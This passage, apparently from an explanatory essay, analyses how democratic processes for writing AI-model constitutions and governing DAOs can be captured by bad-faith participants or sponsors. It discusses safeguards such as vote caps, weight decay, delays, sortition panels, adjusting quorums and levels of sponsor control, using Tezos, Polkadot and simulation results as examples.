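Flooding adds little harmful text to the constitution, but it keeps good text out because the committee can deal with only 20 items a round. Averaged over all levels of bad faith, the flooded committee ended with 2,737 items waiting and adopted 40% of the harmless proposals. Under the other attack, the committee ended with 444 items waiting and adopted 67% of the harmless proposals. The committee couldn't keep up even when every citizen was honest, so a long queue isn't proof of an attack by itself.

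Tolerating 55% sounds impressive, but the model assumes that all the developers are honest. If 55% of the citizens are bad, they fill only about 14 of the 50 seats. The results for different shares of developer seats show how much depends on this:

| Seats held by developers | Typical share of harmless provisions when at least 75% of citizens act in bad faith |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
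| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The protection therefore comes from the sponsor's own seats. Suppose every citizen on the committee is bad and half the seats belong to honest developers. A harmful provision can expect

$$25\times0.95+25\times0.15=27.5$$

votes, and it needs 25. With 38 honest developers and 12 bad citizens, it can expect about 17 and fails.

The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. If 25 developers act in bad faith and all 25 citizens are honest, a harmful provision again receives an expected 27.5 votes. If the bad-faith developers hold 38 seats, it receives about 38, and the citizens cannot block it. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats therefore protects the process from citizens but makes it depend entirely on developers. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the citizens' power. However, the simulation does not test what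 happens if the sponsor, who is the earliest participant, acts in bad faith.

Three other assumptions matter. The bad citizens don't coordinate, although a real group trying to take over would. The committee never changes, so an unlucky draw lasts for the whole run. A fifth of the provisions the committee settles become "core", and nobody can review them after that. This favours whoever controls the committee first, since a harmful provision that becomes core in the second round is still there in the hundredth. Beltoft and colleagues say that a real process might allow some review of core provisions.

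Their proposal also includes a useful way to detect capture. When a lasting disagreement follows social lines, the constitution shows the minority's wording beside the majority's and lists who supported each. Anyone can then see whether the same group is in the minority in version after version.

### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards are rules too, so twenty people with 80% of the votes can repeal any of them under a two-thirds threshold. A group therefore needs to adopt its safeguards before it hands out the votes. It should also count people instead of tokens when somebody proposes removing a safeguard.

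A *cap* limits how many tokens count. If the group of a hundred counted at most one token per person, the twenty would have 20 votes in total and the eighty would also have 20. The twenty would therefore hold 50% of the vote, the same share as with square roots. False accounts defeat a cap just as easily, so its main drawback is the need to check identities, which costs money and excludes people who have good reason to stay anonymous.

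Voting weights could also shrink over time. If the early members' tokens lost half their weight every year while everyone else's kept theirs, the twenty would have 67% of the votes after one year, 50% after two and 33% after three. If all tokens shrank at the same rate, the twenty would stay at 80% until newcomers received fresh ones. Decay penalises founders who are still doing most of the work, and some may leave. It can also disadvantage latecomers if it depends on when a vote is cast. Bhatt and colleagues mention that Arbitrum, another blockchain organisation, gives late votes in its Security Council elections less weight, falling to nothing at the deadline. This discourages last-minute attempts to swing the result, but it also reduces the influence of people who hear about the election late.

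*Delaying* a rule change is a less burdensome safeguard. If the change takes effect three months after the vote, members have time to notice it, object and call another vote. The delay also slows urgent repairs unless there is an exception for emergencies, and a group that wants to seize control will look for an emergency to justify using it. The delay has to be long enough for people to act. Steem's users needed thirteen weeks to withdraw all their locked tokens, so a month's notice would have let them take out only about a third.

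A related precaution is to count only votes that people held before a proposal appeared. In April 2022 an attacker took $182 million from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, by borrowing enough tokens to reach a two-thirds majority and repaying them almost immediately. The high threshold did not prevent this because the attacker could borrow enough votes to meet it.

With *scheduled re-ratification*, a rule expires unless members renew it. Its effect depends on what happens if they don't. If unequal weights stayed in force until two-thirds of the tokens voted against them, the twenty could keep their advantage. If weights returned to one vote per person every two years unless most members renewed them, the twenty would have to persuade at least 31 others. Supporters of a rule would have to campaign regularly to keep it, and members may find it hard to plan because the rules could lapse.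 People who dislike a good rule would also get regular chances to remove it.

The group could hand rule changes to a separate panel drawn by lot. If 20 of its 100 members joined early and it picks 12 members at random, the chance that early members fill a majority of the seats is only about 1 in 500. But this assumes that everyone invited accepts. If early members always accept and later ones accept one invitation in ten, there are 28 willing people, and 20 of them are early members. The group would have to pay people for their time and publish the refusal rates. It should also draw a new panel for each decision, so that one bad draw can't do lasting harm. The drawbacks are the expense and the risk that panel members know little about the rules they are making.

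*Outside review* can stop a majority that controls everything else, as the Swiss court did in Innerrhoden. But the reviewer then has power over the group, and somebody has to choose the reviewer. The sponsor is the obvious candidate for an AI panel, but using the sponsor would bring back the problem with the developers' seats. An arbiter whom the sponsor pays but can't dismiss during a fixed term would be safer. Limiting the arbiter to a short list of questions, such as whether a change takes away somebody's vote, would still help.

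### Quorums that adjust

A quorum stops a handful of people from changing the rules while everyone else is away. If it is too high, nothing passes, so some groups let it vary.

Tezos, a blockchain launched in 2018, has changed its quorum by the same process that the quorum governs. Its validators vote on amendments to the software, which contains the voting rules, and an amendment needs 80% of the yes and no votes. At first the quorum was also 80%, and after each vote it moved a fifth of the way towards the actual turnout. In 2019 the validators approved an amendment called Babylon that kept it between 20% and 70%. If $A$ is a running average of past turnout, the quorum became

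$$Q=0.2+0.5A$$

With this formula, a steady turnout meets the quorum only if it is at least 40%. If turnout settled at 30%, the quorum would approach 35% and amendments would fail. Under the original rule, the quorum would have kept falling with turnout, so a few remaining insiders could eventually have met it by themselves. The floor prevents this, but at the risk that low turnout blocks all amendments. In 2021 the validators approved another amendment, Edo, which added about two weeks between the final vote and the switch to the new software. Tezos shows that a group can use a single process to make its own rules somewhat safer, at least when changes need an 80% majority.

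On Polkadot, a proposal needs overwhelming approval to pass early in the vote and less as the deadline approaches. Bhatt and colleagues suggest ending a vote, whether the proposal is passing or failing, as soon as the remaining voters are unlikely to reverse the result. The lead required depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left.

The researchers used the earlier half of 952 past referendums to set up the rule and replayed the later half to test it. With a 2% error tolerance, the rule reached the median decision 15 days sooner than Polkadot's existing system in a 28-day voting period. In 1.7% of cases, the decision differed from what a majority of accounts wanted at the deadline. Two of the three researchers work at Parity Technologies, which develops software for Polkadot.

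This saves a lot of time on ordinary decisions such as grants, but it would be a mistake for rule changes. The test compares early voters with everyone who voted by the deadline, not with the many people who never voted, and closing a vote on day 11 favours people already paying attention. The test also excludes Polkadot's "Root" category, which covers the most far-reaching proposals, including upgrades to the system's own code, because a queue there distorts the timing. A group could use the fast rule for spending and keep the full 28 days for anything that affects how it votes.

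### How much power the sponsor has handed over

All these measures concern power among participants. They matter less if the sponsor can ignore the result. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for that, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Here it is for a panel's rule on medical advice:

| Level | What the participants control |
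|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company writes the rule |
| 1 | They make recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | They write the rule, and it takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Their rule is binding if it is feasible and within the panel's remit |
| 4 | Binding votes also start automatically, for example whenever the company is about to release a model |
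| 5 | They also decide when and how to hold votes, through several bodies that check one another |

The exercises companies have run with the public have been at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's exercise informed the development of its models, and OpenAI's survey did the same. A group that votes on its own voting rules needs level 5, at least for the decisions in its remit. The food project doesn't fit neatly into one level, because participants set the voting weights, a level 5 kind of power, but the staff could overrule every result.

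A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let a panel make binding decisions about how its model discusses politics, but only ask for advice on when to release the model. This makes the scale more useful than a single verdict on whether a company is democratic.

A high level does not protect against capture, however, because the scale measures how much power the sponsor has given up, not who received it. A DAO in which three delegates decide everything could be at level 5. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether its participants are representative and whether it resists manipulation. They warn that moving up the levels too soon could bind a company to poorly made decisions.

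The level can also be misleading if the sponsor takes part. A committee with 38 developers and 12 citizens could issue binding decisions and look like level 3, even though the developers could pass anything without any citizen votes. An outsider judging such a process should count the sponsor's seats before looking at what the committee is allowed to decide.

A company that doubts its panel can make the panel's decisions binding for a limited time, such as two years. If a small group takes over the panel, the company can let the arrangement expire. But the company could also do this because it dislikes the decisions, so it should publish the conditions for renewal at the start, including the turnout and share of newcomers it expects.
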